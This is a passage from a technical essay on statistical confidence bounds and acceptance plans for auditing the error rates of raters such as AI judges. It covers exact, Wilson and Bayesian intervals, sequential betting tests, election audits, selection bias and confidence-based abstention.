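The interval misses the rater's true error rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. The upper limit falls below the true rate only when the sample has so few errors that the test rejects the true rate, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Likewise, the lower limit is above the true rate only when the sample has too many errors, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time.

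Nobody has to solve the equation by trial and error. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) distribution puts a share q of its probability, then

lower limit = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

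upper limit = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

When x is zero, the lower limit is simply zero.

### One-sided bounds

An auditor who needs only an upper limit on a rater's error rate can put the whole 5% risk on one side. The one-sided upper bound is B(0.95; x + 1, n − x). For 6 errors in 200, a spreadsheet computes it as BETA.INV(0.95, 7, 194), which gives 5.8%, compared with 6.4% for the two-sided bound. With no errors, the formula reduces to the one in the previous table. It also reproduces PCAST's figure for fingerprint examiners, where 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons gave an upper bound of 1 in 306.

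| Errors found | 50 checks | 100 checks | 200 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 7.6% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 22.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

A one-sided bound suits a decision about whether to rely on a rater, because it does no harm if the rater's true error rate is below the bound. A two-sided interval is better for publishing an accuracy figure or comparing raters, where an estimate can mislead by being too high or too low. The auditor should choose between them before seeing the results. Someone who reports the upper bound after a good result and the lower bound after a bad one takes a 5% risk of error with each bound, and may be wrong up to 10% of the time.

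### The normal approximation and its repairs

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval. Writing p̂ for the observed share x/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 6 errors in 200 this gives 0.6% to 5.4%. Both ends are lower than those of the exact interval, and most auditors care about the upper end. The formula uses the observed share to estimate how much samples vary, so a sample that happens to contain few errors also produces an unusually narrow interval. With no errors, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the auditor checked three cases or 200.

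This happens in real evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed intervals for language models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some of the normal intervals had no width, and others extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.)

Edwin Wilson proposed a repair in 1927. Wilson's interval measures the scatter that each candidate rate would produce, instead of the scatter implied by the observed share. It keeps every p for which

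|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

For 6 errors in 200 checks, this is 3.9% ± 2.5 points, or 1.4% to 6.4%. With no errors, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is 1.9% for 200 checks. Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is about the error rate the auditor would have observed with four more checks, two of them errors. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull used this to develop a method simple enough to teach in a classroom, which adds two errors and two correct verdicts to the data and then applies the ordinary normal formula.

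A Bayesian interval begins with a prior distribution for the error rate. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after x errors in n checks is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the 95% interval is

B(0.025; a + x, b + n − x) to B(0.975; a + x, b + n − x)

Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

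| Method, two-sided 95% | 6 errors in 200 | No errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.6% to 5.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 1.1% to 6.4% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Agresti–Coull | 1.3% to 6.6% | 0% to 2.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.3% to 6.1% | 0% to 1.2% |

With six errors, the choice among the last five rows hardly matters. With none, the Jeffreys interval is noticeably more optimistic than the rest.

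### How often the intervals are right

Statisticians can calculate a method's coverage for any true rate and sample size. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports such calculations for the normal interval and finds that its coverage varies erratically, even in large samples. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 checks to 79.2% with 592.

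The drop occurs because the upper limit for a sample with one error is about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% with 591 checks and just below it with 592. Samples with exactly one error occur about 15% of the time, and the extra check makes the interval miss the true rate in all of them. A common textbook rule allows the normal interval once the expected number of errors reaches 5 or 10, but Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can still fall to about 87.5% or 92.6%, respectively, however large the sample.

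Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated datasets of sizes common in AI evaluation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data many times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one of these two and consider the exact interval too wide.

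The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, including many near 50%, where the normal approximation works best. The shortfall is larger for good raters, whose error rates are close to zero. A rater that errs on 2% of cases will make no errors in 100 checks 13% of the time. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true error rate, so its coverage for that rater is about 87%.

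The test also favored the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval must contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary in small samples, though the excess width shrank quickly with more data.

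Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, looked at conditions closer to those of an audit. The study covers AI systems that classify texts, with true performance between 50% and 95% and sample sizes from 10 to 250. These are the coverage figures for 95% intervals:

| Method | Coverage in Anglin's simulations |
|---|---|
| Normal, true performance 95%, 10 cases | 40% |
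| Normal, true performance 95%, 20 cases | 66% |
| Wilson, worst result | 89% |
| Agresti–Coull, worst result | at least 92.5% |
| Exact | at least 95%, as its construction guarantees |

The 40% arises because a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes no mistakes in 60% of samples of ten, and the normal interval fails in every one of them. Even a larger test can leave only ten or twenty relevant cases because, as Anglin points out, only some of the checked texts count towards each measure. In the running example, only about 36 of the 200 checks count towards the false-pass rate.

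Anglin recommends the Agresti–Coull interval as the default for independent texts, mainly for its simplicity, and calls the Wilson and exact intervals reasonable alternatives.

### Why an auditor may still want the exact bound

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% confidence interval should have coverage of at least 95% or just close to it. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many researchers regard the exact interval as the "gold standard", while others find it too conservative. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, which widens its intervals. They prefer methods whose coverage stays near 95%, even if it sometimes falls a little below.

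Several statisticians objected in comments published with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is not as bad as too little.

For an auditor who has to guarantee a maximum error rate, I think the objectors' side is stronger.

Approximate 95% upper bounds can fall below the true error rate more than 5% of the time when that rate is low, as it is for a good rater. A rater that errs on 1% of cases will make no errors in 200 checks 13% of the time, and the one-sided 95% Jeffreys bound will then be 0.95%, which is too low. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound for the same record is 1.33%, but a rater with a true rate of 1.34% would produce that record 6.7% of the time. Thulin excludes the one-sided Wilson bound from the comparison because it performs poorly.

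More checks raise the minimum coverage only slowly. Thulin found that, for true rates between 1% and 99%, the two-sided Jeffreys interval's coverage can drop to about 88% with 250 checks, and Wilson's to about 93%. Even with 2,000 checks, neither interval has a minimum coverage above 94%.

The Wilson interval's worst failures are less of a worry to auditors because they make a rater look worse than it is. Brown and colleagues show that the interval's coverage falls to about 83.8% when the true error rate is near 0.18/n, or 0.09% for 200 checks. A rater that good makes at least one error in the checked cases about 16% of the time, and the lower limit is then slightly above the true rate, though the upper limit remains correct.

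The guarantee widens the interval only a little. Thulin calculates that, with n checks, the exact two-sided interval is wider than the approximate ones by about 1/n on average, or half a percentage point for 200 checks. The exact one-sided bound is higher than good approximate bounds by about half that. To get an interval 5 points wide, an auditor needs about 40 more checks with the exact method than with the Jeffreys interval, for any true rate from 5% to 95%. At a true rate of 5%, the exact method needs about 330 checks instead of 290.

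Some shorter two-sided intervals also guarantee 95% coverage, and Corcoran and Mehta recommend them. Thulin prefers Clopper–Pearson because the alternatives have odd properties, such as a 90% interval that extends outside the 95% one. No such improvement is possible for one-sided bounds. Suppose another rule, whose bound never falls as the number of errors rises, gave a lower bound than the exact one for six errors. If the true rate were between the two bounds, the new rule's bound would be too low whenever the sample had six errors or fewer. That happens more than 5% of the time at any rate below the exact bound, so the new rule would break the 95% guarantee.

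The exact one-sided bound is a sensible choice for a guarantee, and the Wilson interval for a general description of a rater's accuracy.

### Stratified samples

The formulas need adapting when the auditor samples passes and fails separately. One safe method is to compute a 97.5% upper bound for each group and weight the two bounds by group size. Each bound is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so both are correct at least 95% of the time.

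In the earlier stratified example, experts found 6 errors among 150 passes and 10 among 50 fails. The upper bounds on the two error rates are 8.5% and 33.7%, so the combined bound is 0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 33.7%, or 13.5%. The normal approximation gives 10.0%. The combined bound is higher than it needs to be because the two error rates are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at once.

The safe upper bound is most useful when one group has very few checks. In the example where an auditor checked 190 unsure verdicts and only 10 confident ones, the standard formula typically gave an error rate of 3.0% ± 0.7 points. The safe upper bound is about 31%, because confident verdicts make up nine-tenths of the total, and ten checks that found no errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 30.8% among them.

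### Clustered checks

The earlier calculation for clustered cases follows a general formula. If each cluster contributes B checks and errors within a cluster have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(B − 1))

For ten answers about each of 20 documents, with a correlation of 0.3, this gives the 54 effective checks calculated earlier. Anglin recommends reducing this further when there are few clusters, because the data then show only roughly how much clusters differ. The auditor multiplies n_eff by (z/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. For 20 documents, t is 2.09 and the effective sample falls to 47.

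Suppose the 200 checks contained 6 errors. The auditor keeps the observed rate of 3% but replaces 200 with 47 in the Wilson formula, which widens the interval from 1.4%–6.4% to 0.7%–12.4%.

Anglin simulated sampling with and without this adjustment, using a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that is right 90% of the time on average but does better on some people's writing than on others'. The correlation within each person's texts was only about 0.1, but with samples of about 30 texts per person, Agresti–Coull intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value about 65% of the time. The formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, so these intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. With 20 people, adjusting for the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the correction for few clusters raised it to 94.7%.

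Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage at every sample size. They knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for this case. Anglin's adjusted Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals now provide one, at least under the conditions tested, and can be computed with a calculator.

Anglin also shows that smaller clusters narrow the interval. With 400 texts, a correlation of 0.1 and performance of 90%, the margin is ±4.3 points for clusters of 10 and ±9.3 points for clusters of 50.

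A sample with no errors can't show how errors cluster. If 200 clean checks on 20 documents were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%. If the auditor assumes a correlation of 0.3 between checks on the same document, the bound is about 5.4%. An auditor who doesn't want to assume a value for the correlation can count each document as a single check, which gives 13.9%.

### Small populations

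For a small batch, the auditor can calculate the tighter bound directly. Suppose a batch of N verdicts contains D errors and the auditor checks n verdicts at random. Each error has probability 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all D are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^D, or exactly C(N − D, n)/C(N, n). If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound is the largest D for which this chance is at least 5%.

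| Batch size | Most errors consistent with 200 clean checks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 147 | 1.5% |

The bound depends much more on the number of checks than on the share of the batch they cover. Checking 200 of 10,000 verdicts gives almost the same bound as checking 200 of 10 million.

The difference between a batch and similar future cases also matters for AI benchmarks. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its "generalized accuracy" on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. An auditor who checked all 250 verdicts in a batch and found no errors would know that the batch's error rate was zero, but the upper bound on the error rate for similar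 future cases would still be 1.2%.

### How much the prior matters

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect on the result as a errors and b right verdicts from earlier checks. That makes it easy to see when the prior will dominate. These are one-sided 95% upper bounds under four priors, with the exact bound for comparison:

| Starting point | 0 errors in 30 | 6 errors in 200 | 60 errors in 2,000 |
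|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 98): like 2 errors in 100 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 6.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Beta(10, 90): like 10 errors in 100 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Exact bound, no prior | 9.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

After 30 checks, a pessimist's bound on the error rate is more than three times an optimist's, mostly because of what each believed beforehand. The two bounds are nearly equal after 2,000 checks. Prior beliefs have an even larger effect on claims that errors are very rare.

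Thulin points out why the exact upper bound is close to the uniform-prior bound: the exact bound uses Beta(x + 1, n − x) and the uniform prior leads to Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), which differ by a single right verdict. A Bayesian would get the exact bound by starting with one error and no right verdicts, so it is slightly more cautious than the uniform-prior bound.

An informative prior is reasonable when it comes from real evidence, such as last year's audit of the same rater on the same kind of work. If that audit found 2 errors in 100 checks and nothing relevant has changed, using Beta(2, 98) is much like pooling the two samples. But if the developer has since updated the judge, or the cases have become harder, the old checks may deserve little weight. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars, and warn that a subjective prior can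 introduce bias. An auditor who uses an informative prior should also report the bound without it, so readers can see how much the new checks contribute.

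## Accepting, rejecting or restricting a rater

Financial auditors regularly use error bounds to make decisions. To find out whether a company's staff really get a second signature on large payments, they first set a tolerable rate, the highest error rate they would accept. They then check a random sample of payments, and rely on the procedure only if the upper bound on its error rate is no higher than the tolerable rate. This method, called attribute sampling, is still in everyday use. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), a guide for auditors of US federal agencies, revised its example documents for the method in June 2026. Attribute sampling can also be used to decide whether to rely on a rater.

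### Acceptance plans

An acceptance plan sets how many random verdicts to check and how many errors to allow. For a tolerable rate of 5% at 95% confidence, an auditor can check 59 verdicts and allow no errors, check 93 and allow one, or check 124 and allow two. Under each plan, the rater passes exactly when its one-sided exact bound is at most 5%. A rater that errs on 5% of cases passes slightly less than 5% of the time.

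The second plan is more likely to accept a good rater. A rater that errs on 1% of cases has a 55% chance (0.99^59) of passing the first plan, which requires 59 checks without an error. Its chance of passing the second plan, which allows one error in 93 checks, is 76% (39% for no errors plus 37% for exactly one).

| Checks | Errors allowed | Chance of refusing a 1% rater | Chance of refusing a 2% rater |
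|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% | 70% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% | 56% |
| 124 | 2 | 13% | 45% |
| 181 | 4 | 4% | 30% |
| 234 | 6 | 1% | 19% |

The 59-check plan needs the fewest checks, but it refuses nearly half of the raters whose error rate is one fifth of the limit. To have a 95% chance of passing, a rater must err less than once in 1,000 cases. Under the 234-check plan, a rater with an error rate of 1.4% has the same chance. A refusal after 59 checks is therefore weak evidence that a rater is bad, and an auditor who expects a decent rater to make some mistakes should plan for more checks.

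Zero-error plans make more sense for procedures that should never fail. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, tells its auditors to use 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, tolerate an exception rate of 5% to 10%, and accept no exceptions in the sample. This requires 22 to 90 checks without an exception, depending on the confidence level and tolerated rate.

An auditor should also ask whom a plan's "95%" protects. The sampling plans for farm products in the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 43* accept a lot at the stated quality level about 95% of the time, which protects the producer from an unfair refusal. Checking 35 verdicts and allowing at most one error would give the same protection to a rater with a 1% error rate, but it would also accept a rater with a 5% error rate 47% of the time.

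### Age checks at the till

*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies a zero-error plan to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. The shop may break the law if the software passes a 16-year-old, whereas stopping a 30-year-old only means that an assistant has to spend time checking the customer's age.

The tester runs the software on photographs of people aged 12 to 17 and sets the cut-off just above the highest age estimate, so that the software stops every minor in the test. The tester then measures how many adults would get through without a manual check. Tests with 60, 600 and 1,500 minors give 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5%, 0.5% and 0.2% of minors, respectively.

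The researchers compared two algorithms on a database of faces, with three trained versions of each:

| Minors in the test | Adults passed by CORAL-CNN | Adults passed by OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% to 47% | 51% to 59% |
| 1,550 | 25% to 35% | 5% to 21% |

Every version of OR-CNN looked better than every version of CORAL-CNN in tests with 60 minors, but the order reversed with 1,550. OR-CNN probably makes more of the rare, very large overestimates that a small test tends to miss.

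Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results could make the software look more reliable than it is. However, the 95% guarantee still holds if the minors are a random sample. Let t be the cut-off at which the software would miss exactly 5% of minors. The tester ends up with a cut-off below t only if every minor in the test has an estimate below t, and with 59 minors the chance of that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The main weakness is that the result depends on the mix of ages in the sample, because a 17-year-old passes for an adult far more easily than a 12-year-old. The researchers treat their test sizes as a rule of thumb.

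A zero-error plan also lets one wrong reference answer decide the result. In another set of 215 photographs, about 30 people guessed the age of the person in each one. One person recorded as six years old got an average guess of 43, so the cut-off would have had to be 43. Without that obvious clerical error, it would have been 29. An auditor can have a second expert recheck each apparent error before it counts, but should set this rule in advance and recheck some of the apparent successes too, because rechecking only the errors can only help the rater.

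### Decisions near the threshold

Suppose an auditor accepts any rater with an observed error rate of 5% or less in 200 checks. A rater whose true error rate is exactly 5% will pass 58% of the time. More checks bring the pass rate closer to 50% but no lower, because about half of all samples will fall on each side of the true error rate.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, analyse the same problem in factories. Manufacturers often approve a process if an index of how comfortably it stays within tolerance comes out at 1.33 or more. With n measurements, the chance of approval is approximately

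Φ(√n × (true index − 1.33)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ describes the scatter of the estimate. At a true index of 1.33 this is Φ(0), or one half, whatever n is. Larger samples do narrow the range of true values for which the decision is close to a coin toss, but quadrupling the sample only halves it.

Most decisions are far from this range. Jiang and Yang had 32 measurements for each of 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, and repeatedly resampled them to see how often the decision changed. It almost never changed for at least half of the dimensions, but changed more than 20% of the time for 7.8% of them.

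One suggestion is to add a safety margin to the observed error rate, with the margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of checked cases. For a rater with a 5% limit and 200 checks, the margin is 1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 2.5 percentage points. The auditor would then allow at most four errors instead of ten, the same maximum as under the exact bound.

The margin protects users from bad raters, but it shifts the near-random decisions to raters that comfortably meet the standard. Under the 124-check plan, a rater with a 2% error rate passes 55% of the time, so two such raters will get different decisions about half the time. Auditors should therefore publish the plan and the bound along with the decision.

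When a decision is borderline, a rater's owner may also be tempted to ask for another audit. A rater that errs on 5% of cases has a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten independent 59-check audits, so an auditor who reports only the last audit and omits the other nine misleads readers.

### Why stopping early breaks the guarantee

An auditor who finds one error in 59 checks may want to continue to 93, because one error in 93 is also a pass. After a second error, the auditor may want to continue to 124, where two errors still pass. Each plan is valid by itself, but together they give a bad rater several chances to pass. A rater with a true error rate of 5% passes at the first look 4.8% of the time, by the second 7.5% of the time, and by the third 9.3% of the time. If the auditor is also willing to go on to 153 checks with three errors and 181 with four, the chance reaches 11.7%. With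 unlimited checks, the rater would be certain to pass eventually, because its observed error rate would dip far enough below 5%.

Stopping early to reject a rater doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can't lead to accepting a bad rater. An auditor using the 124-check plan can stop at the third error and reject the rater.

### A sequential method that works

There are ways to look after every check without losing the guarantee. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, use an imaginary series of bets. For a rater with a tolerable rate of 5%, the method works like this:

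1. The auditor starts with a capital of 1.
2. Before each check, the auditor stakes a share s of the capital on the verdict being right. The odds are fair for a rater that errs on exactly 5% of cases, so a right verdict wins 5/95 of the stake and a wrong one loses the whole stake.
3. The auditor checks one random verdict and updates the capital.
4. If the capital reaches 20, the auditor accepts the rater. Until then, the auditor can continue or give up at any time and refuse it.

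The share s may depend on earlier results but not on the check about to happen. If the true error rate is 5%, the capital after one check is on average

0.95 × (1 + s × 5/95) + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 1

times what it was before. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale. If the rater is worse than 5%, the capital falls on average.

The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which states that a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can never go below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can look at every result because the bound covers the whole game.

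With a stake of 80%, each right verdict multiplies the capital by 1.042 and each wrong one by 0.2. After 40 right verdicts, the capital is 5.2. An error on the 41st check cuts it to 1.04. Another 72 right verdicts take it past 20, so the auditor accepts the rater after 113 checks.

| Errors found | Checks needed, fixed plan | Checks needed, betting with an 80% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
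| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The extra checks are needed because the auditor may stop at any of these points. The zero-error plan amounts to staking everything on every check, which is the riskiest way to bet. The auditor reaches 20 after 59 clean checks but loses everything at the first error.

The right stake depends on how often the auditor expects the rater to err. An 80% stake suits a rater that errs on 1% of cases, which will pass after about 120 checks on average. With the same stake, a rater that errs on 2% of cases would need about 370 checks on average, and a 60% stake would cut that to about 250. A poor choice of stake means more checks, but it can't make a bad rater more likely to pass than the guarantee permits.

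The same idea gives an upper bound on the error rate. The auditor plays a separate game against every possible error rate and discards each rate whose game reaches 20. The highest remaining rate is the bound. Statisticians call the series of bounds a confidence sequence. Unlike an ordinary 95% interval, a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of being right at all sample sizes at once.

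### Election audits

Election officials use sequential checks to test whether voting machines reported the right winners. The machine is the rater, and a person who reads the paper ballot supplies the reference answer. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a risk-limiting audit as one that controls the chance of stopping short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. The audit stops early if there is strong evidence that the reported outcome is right, and otherwise continues until people have counted every ballot. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites a statewide audit of this kind that Georgia held in 2024.

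Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob. Waudby-Smith and colleagues score each ballot X as 1 for Alice, 0 for Bob and ½ if it has no valid vote. Alice won only if the average over all ballots is above ½. The auditor draws ballots at random and multiplies the capital after each one by

1 + λ(X − C)

where λ sets the size of the bet. C is the average that the remaining ballots would have if the election were a tie, so it starts at ½ and shifts slightly as the auditor removes ballots. In a large election with λ = 0.2, a vote for Alice multiplies the capital by about 1.1 and a vote for Bob by about 0.9. If Alice really has 55% of the vote, the capital reaches 20 after about 600 ballots on average. With 60% of the vote and λ = 0.4, it takes about 150.

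This is called ballot polling, and it doesn't use the machine's reading of individual ballots. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes the alternative, a comparison audit, in which the voting system first commits to its reading of each ballot or batch and people then compare those readings with the paper. That is much more like checking a rater's verdicts, and it usually needs fewer ballots in close contests. For a 1% risk limit, one method in *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) requires checking a number of ballots equal to about 10 divided by the margin, or about 500 ballots for a 2% margin. But for the last two candidates in Tasmania's very close 2016 count, even a looser 5% limit would have required checking about 16,000 ballots with no errors found.

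These election audits test whether the reported winner is correct, rather than how often the machine misreads ballots. A machine that misreads one ballot in 50 may still report the right winner in a landslide. Someone using an AI judge to compare two models could likewise test only whether people prefer model A, which may take far fewer checks than tightly bounding the judge's error rate.

If the evidence in an election audit stays weak, officials can count every ballot and get the right answer. An auditor of raters usually can't check every verdict. A company with a million verdicts therefore needs to set a maximum number of checks and reject the rater if the capital hasn't reached 20 by then.

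With more than two candidates, the audit has to show that every reported winner beat every reported loser. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes a method that keeps a separate capital for each of these claims and confirms the result once every capital has passed the limit. The method needs no correction for the number of claims, because it can confirm a wrong result only if a false claim passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Similarly, an auditor who accepts a rater only if its false-pass rate and false-fail rate both pass their tests can run each test at 95% confidence without a correction.

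### Choosing the best of several raters

An upper bound on a rater's error rate is less reliable if the rater was chosen for doing best among several on the same checked cases, because it may have done best by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for an AI judge on the same 100 checked cases. Every prompt gives a judge with a true error rate of 10%, and for simplicity the errors are independent between prompts. The best of the 20 will make 4.8 errors on average, so its error rate will appear to be about half what it is. The developer will get a 95% upper bound below 10% for this judge 38% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a single prompt chosen in advance.

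Prompts for the same model usually share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. But besides picking the best prompt, developers often read the judge's mistakes, rewrite the prompt to fix them, and test it on the same cases again. The final prompt may then handle those 100 cases well without being any better on new ones.

Restricting a rater to the subjects it seems good at creates the same bias. If a judge errs on 10% of cases in each of 20 subjects and the auditor checks ten verdicts in each, about seven subjects will show no errors by chance. Those subjects need new checks before anyone can claim the judge is better at them.

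The simplest remedy is to choose the rater on one set of cases and certify it on another. Once the choice is final, the ordinary bound for a single rater applies to its results on the second set, however many prompts the developer tried and even if that number is unknown.

The other remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of raters tested, so each of 20 raters gets 0.25%. The chance that at least one bad rater passes is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, whether or not the raters share mistakes. For a tolerable error rate of 5%, each rater now needs 117 error-free checks instead of 59. All 20 can be checked on the same 117 cases, since each case needs only one reference answer.

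With 117 reference answers, an auditor could test all 20 raters with the correction for multiple tests, or use 58 answers to choose one rater and the other 59 to certify it. The first method can pass several raters and doesn't depend on choosing the right one beforehand. But if the developer has been rewriting prompts, certifying the rater on separate cases is the only safe option, because the correction requires the number of candidates and there is no fixed list to count.

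### Letting the rater abstain

A company can restrict an automated judge to the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people, instead of accepting or rejecting the judge outright. This requires a confidence threshold, and using checked cases to set it again means choosing among many candidates. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method that accounts for this. The user sets a maximum error rate α for the verdicts the judge still gives, and a risk δ that the chosen threshold will break that limit.

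Suppose α and δ are both 10% and people have labelled 500 cases. The auditor starts with a strict threshold and computes the exact upper bound, at 90% confidence, on the error rate among cases at or above it. If the bound is within 10%, the auditor lowers the threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure, the auditor stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. These invented results show the process:

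| Confidence threshold | Cases at or above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 270 | 24 | 8.9% | 12% |

The auditor chooses 0.85, and the judge decides 40% of the cases. Someone who looked only at the observed error rate would have chosen 0.80.

The method needs no Bonferroni correction because the order of the tests is fixed in advance. The auditor can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Jung and colleagues rely on the error rate tending to rise as the threshold falls. The guarantee holds without this, but the method works much better with it, because one unlucky failure early on ends the search. With these settings, the first threshold must also leave at least 22 cases,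 or it can't pass even if none is an error.

The judge can decide more cases when its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident when asked directly how confident they were. They instead gave the judge up to five sets of example verdicts, each imitating a different human annotator, and used the agreement between the resulting answers as its confidence. They also used three models in sequence, from cheap to expensive. A case goes to the next model only if the previous one is unsure about it, and each model gets a third of δ.

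They tested this 1,000 times on each of two collections of human preferences, each time using 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds. The table compares the full method to GPT-4 alone and to GPT-4 with a threshold tuned on the observed error rate, with no allowance for chance.

| Method | Summaries: runs that met 90% agreement | Summaries: cases decided | Chatbot answers: runs that met 85% agreement | Chatbot answers: cases decided |
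|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, tuned threshold | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Full method | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

Tuning the threshold without allowing for chance missed the target about half the time, as expected when the threshold is tuned to meet the target exactly. The full method met the target about 90% of the time, as guaranteed, and decided a similar share of cases. It left 44% of the summary comparisons and 37% of the chatbot comparisons undecided.

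The cases that automated judges leave undecided are harder for people too. When three to five people judged each of a sample of chatbot comparisons, an average of 90% chose the majority answer on cases the automated judges decided, compared with 82% on cases the automated judges left undecided. A company that sends the undecided cases to a single reviewer should therefore expect more disputed verdicts than usual.

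### Searching the web before abstaining

An AI judge may be unsure because it doesn't know a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge look it up. The judge first marks an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it gets the top three results of a web search and marks the answer again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains.

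For each of four question-answering benchmarks, the researchers took 2,000 questions and used half to choose the thresholds. They tried every pair of thresholds and kept the one that decided the most cases while its exact 95% upper bound stayed within α. With α at 20% and Qwen3-8B both answering the questions and judging the answers, the judge decided these shares of cases:

| Benchmark | Memory only | With web search | With web search and Bonferroni correction |
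|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

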